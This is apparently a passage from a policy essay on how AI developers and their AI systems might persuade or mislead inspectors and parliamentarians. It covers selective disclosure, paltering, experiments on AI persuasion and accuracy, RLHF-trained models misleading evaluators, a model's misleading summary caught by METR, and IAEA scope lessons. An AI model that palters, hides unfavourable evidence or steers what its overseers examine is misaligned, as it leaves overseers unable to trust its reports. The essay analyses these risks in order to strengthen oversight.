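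The stricter the overseer, the fewer systems the organization can get approved. If she approves a system only when its probability of being safe is at least *t*, the organization can get at most 0.3/*t* of its systems approved. With a threshold of 0.9, its test can pass only one in 21 unsafe systems, and approvals fall to about 33%. A threshold of 0.5 means she considers approving an unsafe system as bad as rejecting a safe one, and a threshold of 0.9 means she considers it nine times as bad.

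| Test | Safe systems approved (of 30) | Unsafe systems approved (of 70) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test that always tells safe from unsafe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Organization's test, threshold 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Organization's test, threshold 0.9 | 30 | 3.3 | 33.3 |

Seeing the test leaves the overseer with the 0.5 threshold no worse off by her own standard, since she wrongly approves 30 unsafe systems instead of wrongly rejecting 30 safe ones. The people affected by the unsafe systems may consider that outcome worse, which is a reason for whoever writes the overseer's mandate to set the threshold carefully.

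The result also depends on who designs the test. If the overseer could choose, it would pick a test that distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, and approvals would fall to 30%. In practice, the choice of test may look like a technical detail. For example, an organization might look for sabotage only in tasks that take less than an hour, knowing that three in seven unsafe systems misbehave only in longer ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has similar choices, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. OpenAI made a similar decision when it set the scope of METR's investigation, though nothing indicates that it calculated the effect on METR's conclusions.

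The organization also has to know the overseer's threshold. Robertson extended the example to judges who dread losses more than they value gains, and found that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates this aversion. In the example above, an overseer who secretly required a probability of 0.6 would approve nothing, because a pass raises her estimate only to 0.5. A test designed for 0.6 would get 50 approvals, so an organization unsure of her threshold would have reason to offer a more revealing test.

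This model depends heavily on two assumptions, that the overseer knows which test the organization ran and that the organization cannot distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the second can be relaxed. The outcome is the same if the organization may withhold results but can report only what the overseer can verify. They also prove that a persuader gains at least as much in their model as under any other rules of communication. For a rational overseer with these beliefs, 60% is therefore a ceiling, however eloquent the persuader. An AI's persuasive skill can raise it only if real overseers are less rational than the model assumes.

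The ceiling is lower for some decisions that are not a simple yes or no. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician, who then sets a policy anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the preferences they assume, the lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely his interests match the public's, and a slanted study never does better. Industry-funded studies still tend to favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because audiences are not fully rational, sponsors can distort results afterwards, or real interests differ from those in the example.

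### What overseers can infer from silence

An organization often has evidence before anyone asks for it and must then decide how much to hand over. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied such a situation in 1981. In their models, as Kamenica and Gentzkow put it, the speaker "must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth." In theory this freedom helps the speaker very little, because a skeptical listener should infer the worst from silence.

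Suppose that the organization has given each of its systems a safety rating from 1 to 5, that all five ratings are equally common, and that overseers can verify any rating it discloses. If it disclosed nothing, overseers would assume an average rating of 3, so it gains by disclosing the 4s and 5s. Overseers then know that any undisclosed rating is a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the organization gains by disclosing the 3s as well. The undisclosed ratings now average 1.5, so it also gains by disclosing the 2s. Overseers can then infer that any undisclosed rating is a 1.

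This reasoning works only if overseers know that a rating exists. Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985 what happens when they do not. Suppose the organization has rated only half of its systems and cannot prove that a system is unrated. Overseers who hear nothing about a system can no longer assume the worst, because it may be unrated, and the unrated systems are average as a group. If the organization withholds the 1s and 2s, overseers should estimate a system with no disclosed rating at about 2.6. A system rated 1 then looks nearly average, even though the overseers have reasoned perfectly.

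Overseers of an AI organization are usually in this weaker position. In the earlier example of an official who hands over four favorable audits and withholds a fifth, inspectors can infer that the fifth went badly if they know it exists. Otherwise, they have no reason to ask for more. Companies and states also have trade and security secrets worth protecting, and the more good reasons an organization has to withhold information, the less an overseer can conclude from a gap.

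To judge a set of passed safety tests, an inspector needs to know how many tests were run. Suppose a mediocre system passes any given test half the time, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes ten out of ten is about one in a thousand, so ten passes look like strong evidence of safety. But if the organization ran twenty tests, the chance of at least ten passes is 59%, and it can then submit ten true reports of success that are almost no evidence of safety. AI makes tests easy to run and write up, so an organization could have far more than twenty to choose from.

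Medical journals face the same problem with drug trials. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major journals consider a randomized trial only if its sponsors registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Readers then know which results to expect and can ask about any that are missing.

People who know that evidence exists may still infer too little when they aren't shown it. Jin, Luca and Martin reported in 2021 that listeners in their laboratory experiments were not skeptical enough about information that senders withheld. In the rating example, an overseer who assumes that an undisclosed rating is a 3 lets the organization hide every 1 and 2. Inspectors presumably do better, since looking for gaps is part of their job.

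### Paltering between people

Paltering uses true statements to lead a listener to a conclusion, whereas withholding evidence leaves her to draw her own. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Bill Clinton's answer when an interviewer asked about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky. "There is not a sexual relationship," Clinton said, which was true because it had ended months before. In another of the paper's examples, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate. While negotiating her salary, he mentions that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. Both statements are true, but she may well conclude that he has good alternatives.

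Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, most of them about negotiation. More than 1,750 people took part, according to Time. Paltering was common, and many negotiators preferred it to lying. Negotiators who paltered got results similar to those of outright liars and were likely to do better than those who told the truth. But paltering made negotiations more likely to collapse, and it harmed negotiators' reputations once the other side found out.

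Palterers considered their conduct more ethical than lying because each statement was true, and they misjudged how others would see it. The people they misled judged it much as they would a lie, and took it especially badly when the misleading statement answered a direct question.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has denied allegations of data manipulation in other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her four co-authors state who collected the data, three say she was involved in data collection only for the second pilot study, and the fourth says he does not know. She therefore appears not to have collected the data for the six main experiments.

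The findings are somewhat reassuring for overseers, because an organization that deals with the same inspectorate for years risks its reputation each time it palters, perhaps more than its officials realize. But the risk depends on the chance of discovery, and Rogers and colleagues expected paltering to be very hard to detect.

Direct questions may help. Rogers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schweitzer and Croson had people negotiate over a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask direct questions never learned of the fault. Sellers were far more likely to reveal a problem when asked directly, though some lied instead. If an official tells inspectors that the alarm did not sound for three months, they can ask whether it was switched on throughout. He has to admit the truth, refuse to answer, think of another misleading truth or tell a lie for which they can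 hold him responsible. Inspectors can ask this question only if they know the alarm could be switched off.

### Accuracy and persuasiveness in AI

The largest study of AI persuasion at first seems to contradict the claim that AI can persuade with true statements alone, because the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. For their 2025 paper in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims that AI persuaders had made. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and on a sample its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

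When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that the team estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

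These figures could mean that falsehoods persuade, or that an AI which makes more claims also makes more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims were not linked to greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Further training on successful conversations made the smaller and larger Llama models more accurate without making them noticeably more or less persuasive.

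The fabrication test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the averages suggest that a persuader limited to true claims could make many of them. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made about 15 or 16 accurate claims per conversation, more than three times as many as in an average condition.

In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also appeared largely unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

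These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned persuaders to tell the truth. If they reflect cause and effect, an organization with enough true claims would lose little persuasiveness by sticking to them. It would also gain little, because listeners who can't tell that a claim is accurate won't find it more persuasive for being so. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it. When the audience is inspectors or parliamentarians, they may be responsible for overseeing those same people.

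### Telling an AI to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an honesty rule. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the moon landings were faked. Only people who rated its likelihood of being true between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again.

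When allowed to invent evidence, the AI promoted the theories about as well as it refuted them. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

Participants did not notice that an AI promoting a theory was less reliable. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than those of the AI that refuted theories, found it more collaborative, and considered the two about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more when the AI promoted a theory. The truth still had some advantage, since 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

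In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims it made in support of the theories fell from 22.8% in the previous experiment to 5.9%. Its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. When it argued against the theories, the instruction made no significant difference, and it still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

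The comparison is weaker evidence than a single randomized experiment would be. The researchers recruited participants for the third experiment separately, and those participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they call its results exploratory. But the drop was large, and the change in the AI's claims shows that the AI followed the instruction.

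The AI failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote one, and these conversations accounted for much of the drop. Often it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these cases. When the AI did argue for the theory under the accuracy rule, it kept 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had when it was free to make things up, even though 91% of the theories were false and only 2% were true.

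The AI managed this largely by paltering. Costello and colleagues describe how it could stress suggestive facts, leave out context or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the theories rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Fact-checkers cannot flag true claims, and the team warns that paltering by AI at scale may threaten human oversight.

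The fourth experiment gave four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three complied in at least 88% of conversations. Claude raised belief by 23.2 points and Gemini by 16.1, although only 40.7% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini's. The model that fabricated most was not the most persuasive, but the models differ in too many ways for this to prove that falsehoods are useless.

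This experiment also asked participants to write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for a theory had much less effect, and the rises of about 9 points for Claude and Grok were statistically uncertain. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false under their own name. Parliamentarians who have to defend a vote in public may have a similar reason for caution, though a secret ballot would remove it.

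### Private and mixed evidence

An accuracy rule works well against conspiracy theories because the public record contradicts most of them. When GPT-4o tried to argue truthfully that the moon landings were faked, most of the many facts it had learned about them in training contradicted its case. Claims about an organization's own AI often differ from conspiracy theories in two ways.

When the evidence is private, an AI that briefs inspectors on last month's incidents can draw only on the files it is given. If staff give it the four favorable audits and withhold the fifth, it can fully comply with an instruction to be accurate and still leave the inspectors with a false picture. It cannot check the files against a public record to find out that an audit is missing. A rule about what the AI may say does not prevent this, because staff select the evidence before the AI writes the briefing.

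The evidence may also be mixed. Whether a system is safe enough to deploy usually depends on many findings, some reassuring and some worrying, and on how much risk is acceptable. An advocate can build a case for either answer from true statements. Costello and colleagues did not test questions of this sort. In their results, the accuracy rule reduced the AI's persuasive effect little or not at all when it argued for conclusions that were mostly true, and by about a third when it argued persistently for conclusions that were mostly false. On a question with good evidence on both sides, the reduction would probably be somewhere in between.

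An accuracy rule is still worth having. It removes the crudest deceptions, gives overseers violations to punish, and may lead some models to refuse when the facts strongly contradict what they are told to argue. But its effect depends on the model, and an organization that trains its own model can train it to keep arguing anyway. The experiments with GPT-5.2 show that developers can build a model that mostly refuses to mislead, while those with the other three models show that they do not always do so. Overseers would have to check the model's instructions and behavior themselves before relying on its refusals.

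Corrections worked well in these experiments. After an AI had promoted a theory, participants learned that it might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The second AI had the full transcript, the first AI's instructions and a public record. An organization's critics would need similar access to correct a truthful but misleading briefing. They would find few false claims to rebut and would have to supply the facts the organization had left out.

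## Whether the results apply to inspectors and parliamentarians

No published experiment appears to have tested AI persuasion on serving legislators, inspectors or auditors. Nearly all participants so far have been members of the public, giving opinions on questions that someone else would decide. The evidence about overseers is therefore indirect. It comes from attempts to persuade the public outside the laboratory, experiments in which humans briefed mayors and state legislators, and studies of how knowledge and suspicion affect how people respond to an AI.

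### The skeptics' case

Participants in a laboratory experiment have agreed to sit through an argument. Skeptics think this makes the results misleading, because most people never give a persuasive AI that much attention.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

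Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the shift was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

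Chen and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025. They borrowed a model from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before she can accept it. Most AI experiments measure only acceptance. After adding the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But campaigns could expand their ordinary methods much more easily, because buying more advertising is simpler than getting more voters to talk with a chatbot.

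The team made that estimate when it had found AI no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The newer models in the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues were more persuasive than a campaign video, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter but would not make it easier to find people willing to listen.

Campaigns for the US midterm elections of November 2026 had difficulty getting voters to converse with AI agents. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains AI agents to text voters, sent over 3 million messages and got over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is about one conversation for every 85 messages. Even if each had been as persuasive as the open conversation in Kalla's experiment, the firm would have persuaded only about 7,000 people.

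In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news however much AI produces, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to bring about at scale. Both are forecasts by researchers who know the experimental results and doubt that they will hold outside experiments.

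In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that superhuman persuasion should have visible effects if every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use it, but he finds no evidence of any. The midterms seem to support him. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the elections reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent more than US$187 million promoting close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, but the Democrats won in a landslide. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

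This is good evidence that reaching people is hard, but weaker evidence about the effect on those who are reached. Many of the advertisements used AI to alter photographs or to show scenes too absurd to believe, which has little in common with a 14-minute exchange of arguments. The effect of successful conversations would also be hard to detect in an election. If a campaign got 1% of voters to talk with its AI and raised its support among them by 3 points, its total support would rise by 0.03 points, which is too small for any poll to detect.

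### Briefings that overseers must attend

The public's limited attention protects it from persuasion, but this should protect overseers less. Inspectors have to read what an organization gives them before they can write a report, and a committee has to hear the witnesses it summons. Nobody has tested this inference on people with oversight duties. It rests on the 21-point shift after one open conversation in Kalla's experiment, the result skeptics cite least.

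If an organization's AI talked with all 12 members of a committee and they responded as Kalla's participants did, two or three would change their answer. Vector Political needed roughly a thousand text messages to get 12 conversations.

The cost of persuasion would protect overseers even less. If persuading each person cost $74,000, a thousand times the upper estimate by Chen and colleagues, persuading a majority of 351 members in a 700-seat assembly would cost about $26 million. OpenAI was spending that much every seven or eight weeks on the search of its own records that it described to the Australian committee.

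The laboratory results may overstate the effect on inspectors and parliamentarians. Members of parliament can attend a briefing without listening, and many read a summary by their staff instead of the document. The laboratory effects also come from private text conversations, whereas a briefing is usually a document or a talk by an official. In the 2025 study in *Science*, a written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. Overseers would be exposed to the full effect only if they talked with the organization's AI themselves, for example to ask it about a long technical report.

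A short exchange can still be effective. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In one version, the AI had to keep its replies as short as possible while remaining persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. The limits that erased AI's lead over champion debaters were much tighter.

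An inspector who uses the organization's AI as a research assistant for months is closer to Kalla's covert group. The tiny effect in that group is somewhat reassuring, and it is evidence against Beth Barnes's expectation that a helpful assistant would gradually gain influence over its users. But the covert effect on an inspector could be larger, for two reasons. Kalla's chatbot could argue only when people raised one economic policy, while an inspector asks about the organization all day. She also has fewer ways to check the answers than a citizen has on economic policy, which newspapers and politicians discuss constantly.

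Researchers have hardly studied repeated open persuasion, which a permanent inspectorate would face. The quiz takers who gradually stopped following Claude when it was wrong had a new chance to notice its errors with each question. An overseer who approves a system may not learn for years, if ever, whether the briefing misled her.

### From opinions to decisions

Persuading overseers matters because it could change what they do, but most of the experiments measured attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both attitudes and behavior in two experiments with 14,779 people. The AI persuaded people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but the researchers found no sign of a correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior. They also tried eight strategies designed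 to change behavior, and all eight outperformed the strategy that had worked best on attitudes.

A persuader that moves opinions by 13 points may therefore move votes by much less, or by more if it pursues votes directly. Voting in a committee is more like stating an opinion than donating is, because the member spends none of her own money. But a vote can do her serious harm in other ways, a risk that the petitions and donations in these experiments did not carry.

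*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people preferred AI advice to human advice, but neither changed what they did. Most of the 572 participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with one of the remaining participants, who acted as advisers, and some with nobody.

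In the experiment with Save the Children, canvassers and an AI raised donations, but their task was to get people to give. An adviser who helps someone think through a decision has a different task. So if an overseer likes the organization's AI or finds it useful, that is poor evidence that it has influenced her decisions. Feeling uninfluenced is also poor evidence that it hasn't, because people in other experiments were bad at judging the persuaders they talked to.

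### Mayors and state legislators

Experiments on officials have so far used human briefers. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) describe the largest, which they ran in Brazil with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have wide powers over matters such as primary schooling and sanitation.

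In the first of two experiments, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood program would raise children's test scores in their own town. They then saw only the location and sample size of a real study of such a program, and could buy its result with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who learned the result moved their estimates toward it.

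About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates. The rest showed little sign of favoring results that confirmed their views, or of treating good news differently from bad, although the experiment could not measure either tendency very precisely. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but Hjort and colleagues calculated that they probably still gave sample size less weight than a perfectly rational person would.

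An organization that chooses which true findings to report could exploit that weakness. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 2% of tasks. A test of 20 tasks will show no misbehavior about two times in three, while a test of 200 tasks will show none less than once in 50. If the organization runs many small tests and reports only those that showed no misbehavior, an overseer who pays too little attention to sample size will be more reassured than she should be.

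The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend a 2016 convention in Brasília and invited them to an optional 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained what studies had found about such letters and gave the mayors a printed summary. Surveys of municipal officials 15 to 24 months later showed that attending made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. In the control group, 32% used them.

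The mayors and their tax officials had also changed their beliefs, and many of the officials had presumably heard about the letters from the mayor. In the AI experiments, views had mostly drifted back within 5 to 10 months. One likely reason for the difference is that the mayors could use what they had learned. Once a municipality has started sending letters, it can continue even if the mayor forgets the argument for them.

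Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came to the session, so the average effect across everyone the researchers invited was about 4 points. Officials' attention is also scarce when they can choose whether to attend, which limits how much they can be persuaded. A rule that makes inspectors hear the organization out removes much of that protection.

There are reasons to expect overseers to respond less than the mayors did. Reminder letters are cheap and few people object to them. The mayors heard about them from an association they trusted and from university researchers with no stake in their decision, whereas an organization under inspection has an interest in the verdict. Hjort and colleagues warn that mayors might receive the same information differently from another source. They also cannot rule out that the session worked partly by drawing attention to tax collection.

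Field experiments in American state legislatures have had mixed results. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, arranged for randomly chosen legislators to receive briefings on pending bills, and found that the briefings made them more likely to support a bill. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, which he wrote with two co-authors, reported null effects from four field experiments in two state legislatures.

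The null results are serious evidence against the assumption that legislators are easy to sway, since lobbying is the closest ordinary equivalent of what the organization would do. They do not prove that lobbying has no effect, because most state legislatures have fewer than 200 members and an experiment in one of them can easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. An effect of that size can decide a close vote. The lobbyists were also human, and AI might be more persuasive. But the effect could remain small if AI is only moderately better, and a more skillful speaker may gain nothing if legislators resist because they discount anyone who speaks for an interest.

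### Knowledge of the subject

Inspectors know more about their field than the average survey participant, and knowledge appears to reduce AI's advantage. In the contests with debaters and other human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI led by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Of the 14 participant characteristics they examined, the only other one that clearly affected AI's lead was how much participants already agreed with the position.

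The reduction is modest. If each further equal step in knowledge cut the lead by another 1.6 points, the lead would vanish only after more than three steps beyond the better-informed group. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue at that rate, because a well-informed member of the public is still far from being a specialist. The figures also measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not how far the better-informed participants moved in total.

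*Just the Facts* suggests why knowledge should help. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, it lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 3.8 points, compared with 9 to 10 points in two versions of the experiment where it could use evidence. If AI persuades mainly by telling people things they did not know, it should be less persuasive to someone who already knows them.

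That protection depends on which facts the overseer knows. A nuclear inspector understands reactors well enough to recognize an implausible measurement. An AI specialist at an inspectorate may know the research on how models sabotage tests as well as anyone at the organization she inspects. But neither can know from training what happened at a particular site last month. When the subject is the organization's own incidents, even a leading expert may start out as uninformed as the participants whose views changed most, and she has to learn the facts from the party that wants to persuade her.

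Expertise may still help in that position, because an expert knows what evidence should exist. For example, she can ask why a system has results for short tasks but none for long ones. The experiments could not measure this advantage because participants had no way to demand documents, yet it may well be the most important difference between an inspector and a survey participant.

### Errors by human evaluators

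Overseers will also have to judge whether an AI's answers are correct, which is a different task from deciding whether they agree with a policy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for producing answers that people rate highly. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers were about a long text and others were computer programs.

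The training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer as correct for the questions about texts, and 18 points more likely for the programs. The models had been rewarded for approval, which they could sometimes earn without a correct answer, though no one had instructed them to mislead.

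An organization could produce the same result without dishonest intent. If it recorded which briefings satisfied its inspectors and trained its AI on those records, the AI would learn what satisfies inspectors. That would include clarity and relevance, but it might also include ways of presenting results that discourage further questions.

The error rates date from 2024 and come from models that are small by current standards. The evaluators also worked under time limits that a serious inspection would not impose, although a parliamentarian with a 300-page report and a vote the next morning might have less than their 10 minutes to check a claim. Later evidence is mixed. In the 2025 study in *Science*, further training on successful persuasive conversations made two Llama models more accurate, so rewarding a model for persuading people does not always make it less accurate.

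Participants in the 2026 contests with debaters were still poor at spotting false claims, but they were members of the public in a short chat, not trained inspectors with time to check.

The professional investigators on METR's visit to OpenAI did better, up to a point. They caught GPT-5.6 Sol's misleading summary of one episode because they examined that episode themselves, but they could not check everything the model wrote this way. Skilled evaluators may make few mistakes about what they check and still depend on the AI for everything else.

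### Parties, public positions and staff

Parliamentarians rarely decide alone. A member who follows her party votes the same way whether or not a briefing has changed her mind, so party discipline can cancel the effect of persuasion on most votes. It protects less when parties let members vote freely, or when the organization persuades whoever sets the party's position.

Parties may not have a position on many of the questions that overseers of AI would face. Whether a developer has tested a model for long enough is more like the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, where AI moved opinion easily, than like the choice between Trump and Harris, where voters were harder to move. Once a question has divided the parties for some years, parliamentarians should become harder to move too.

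Disagreement by itself gave participants little protection against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to the position and 3.7 points among those relatively favorable. Part of this gap may arise because people who already agree with a position have less room to move toward it.

But those participants had shared their views only with a researcher. A parliamentarian who has attacked an organization on television would have to explain to journalists and colleagues why she now supports it. She might privately doubt her position but keep voting for it. No AI experiment has tested people with a public record to defend, so it is unknown how much such a record protects against persuasion. The same reluctance to reverse a public position helps the organization if it persuades members before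 they have taken one.

Staff can protect a member by reading the documents closely and noticing what is missing, but they can also pass the organization's influence on to her. When a member relies on one adviser's two-page summary, an AI can influence her by persuading only the adviser. The experiment in Brazil found that beliefs changed among tax officials whose mayors had been invited to the session. This shows that a briefing's effects can spread within an administration, though there they spread from the politician to the staff.

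### Professional suspicion

Inspectors expect the people they inspect to present things favorably. Survey participants had less reason for suspicion, and in many experiments nobody told them that the AI had a goal. If suspicion greatly weakened AI persuasion, the results would be poor evidence of how easily AI could persuade overseers.

Two experiments tested whether suspicion weakens AI persuasion, and their results conflict. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 9.1 points. The estimate is imprecise enough that the warning could have reduced the effect by up to about 6 points. The AI was also correcting false beliefs with evidence from a public record, so even a wary reader had good reason to accept much of what it wrote.

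*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. The chatbot in the experiment presented itself as outreach from a campaign promoting a policy, so its side was already clear without the disclosure. One version of the disclosure also quoted the AI's instructions word for word. Knowing that a speaker has an interest may therefore affect people differently from knowing how it intends to pursue that interest. Inspectors usually know that an organization has an interest, but they would need access to its AI to learn how the AI intends to pursue it.

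## Shaping what overseers examine and what is proposed to them

The experiments described so far measured whether a persuader changed people's minds or behavior. An organization can also steer its overseers without changing their opinions. A member of parliament who wants strict AI rules may vote for weak ones because nobody has put stricter ones to a vote. An inspector may remain just as suspicious but spend her week examining the wrong records.

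An organization can shape oversight by influencing which sites, records and questions overseers examine, by sending them more material than they can read, or by providing free drafting and analysis to parliamentarians who already agree with it. Most of the evidence is about people using these methods, and claims about what a very capable AI would add are largely inference.

### Sites, records and questions

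Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq mainly checked that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still where it should be. Iraq was running a secret weapons program at the time and, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol*, concealed work from the inspectors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center near Baghdad. The inspectors were checking reactor fuel at the same center, but they could account for every fuel rod correctly and still not know what was happening in other buildings.

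The inspectors also had little information about where else to look. In an account of its first inspections after the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA recalled that the press had speculated for years about clandestine activities, but that the agency had no hard information. National governments had a little more from their own sources, but the inspectors received only sanitized versions of it.

Iraq had agreed to declare all its nuclear material, and it broke its obligations. In April 1991, it submitted a new declaration that was limited to material it had already declared. It also kept hiding things after the war. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how Iraqis buried most of the equipment for one enrichment process, then dug it up and moved it between sites by convoy. While guards kept inspectors out at the front entrance of a military camp, the inspectors photographed one convoy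 trying to leave by the back.

The case shows how much a narrow scope can hide, even from competent inspectors who check everything on their list. It isn't evidence that an honest organization can fool its inspectors, but an organization that openly negotiated a narrow list could get the same result without breaking any rule.

The IAEA had focused on declared material partly out of habit. Between 1991 and 1993, its governing bodies reaffirmed that its existing agreements gave it the right and the duty to ensure that states were not diverting undeclared material either. But inspectors needed more information and access to do that well. In Iraq, the UN Security Council's ceasefire resolution gave them both. One former inspector called these "dream conditions for verification" in a discussion that PNNL, a US national laboratory, published for training.

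Other states, which had not lost a war, had to consent to broader inspections. In 1997, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information and access. When a state fully applies both the protocol and its older agreement, the IAEA can draw conclusions about the absence of undeclared nuclear material as well as about the declared stock. By the end of 2020, it had reached this broader conclusion for 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. But the protocol is voluntary, so a state under inspection still has a say in how far inspectors may look. Iran began applying it provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

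An AI treaty could repeat the older mistake if it let inspectors test only the models that an organization has released. Inspectors might truthfully report that all of them passed while the organization used a more capable model internally. This is a practical risk, since most of the agents that METR studied at OpenAI ran on an internal model.

A capable AI could help an organization negotiate the scope of an inspection by reading all the inspectorate's past reports and predicting which definitions, dates and sampling rules would exclude awkward records. There is no documented case of this, and lawyers can already do similar work by hand, but AI would let the organization examine many more versions of an agreement before proposing one.

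### More than overseers can read

An organization can also disclose everything and still keep overseers from finding what matters. Suppose an inspector has 100 hours and reads 30 pages an hour. If the organization gives her 3,000 pages, she will read them all, including the one that records a failed test. If it gives her 60,000, she can read only one page in 20, so she has a 5% chance of seeing that page unless something points her to it.

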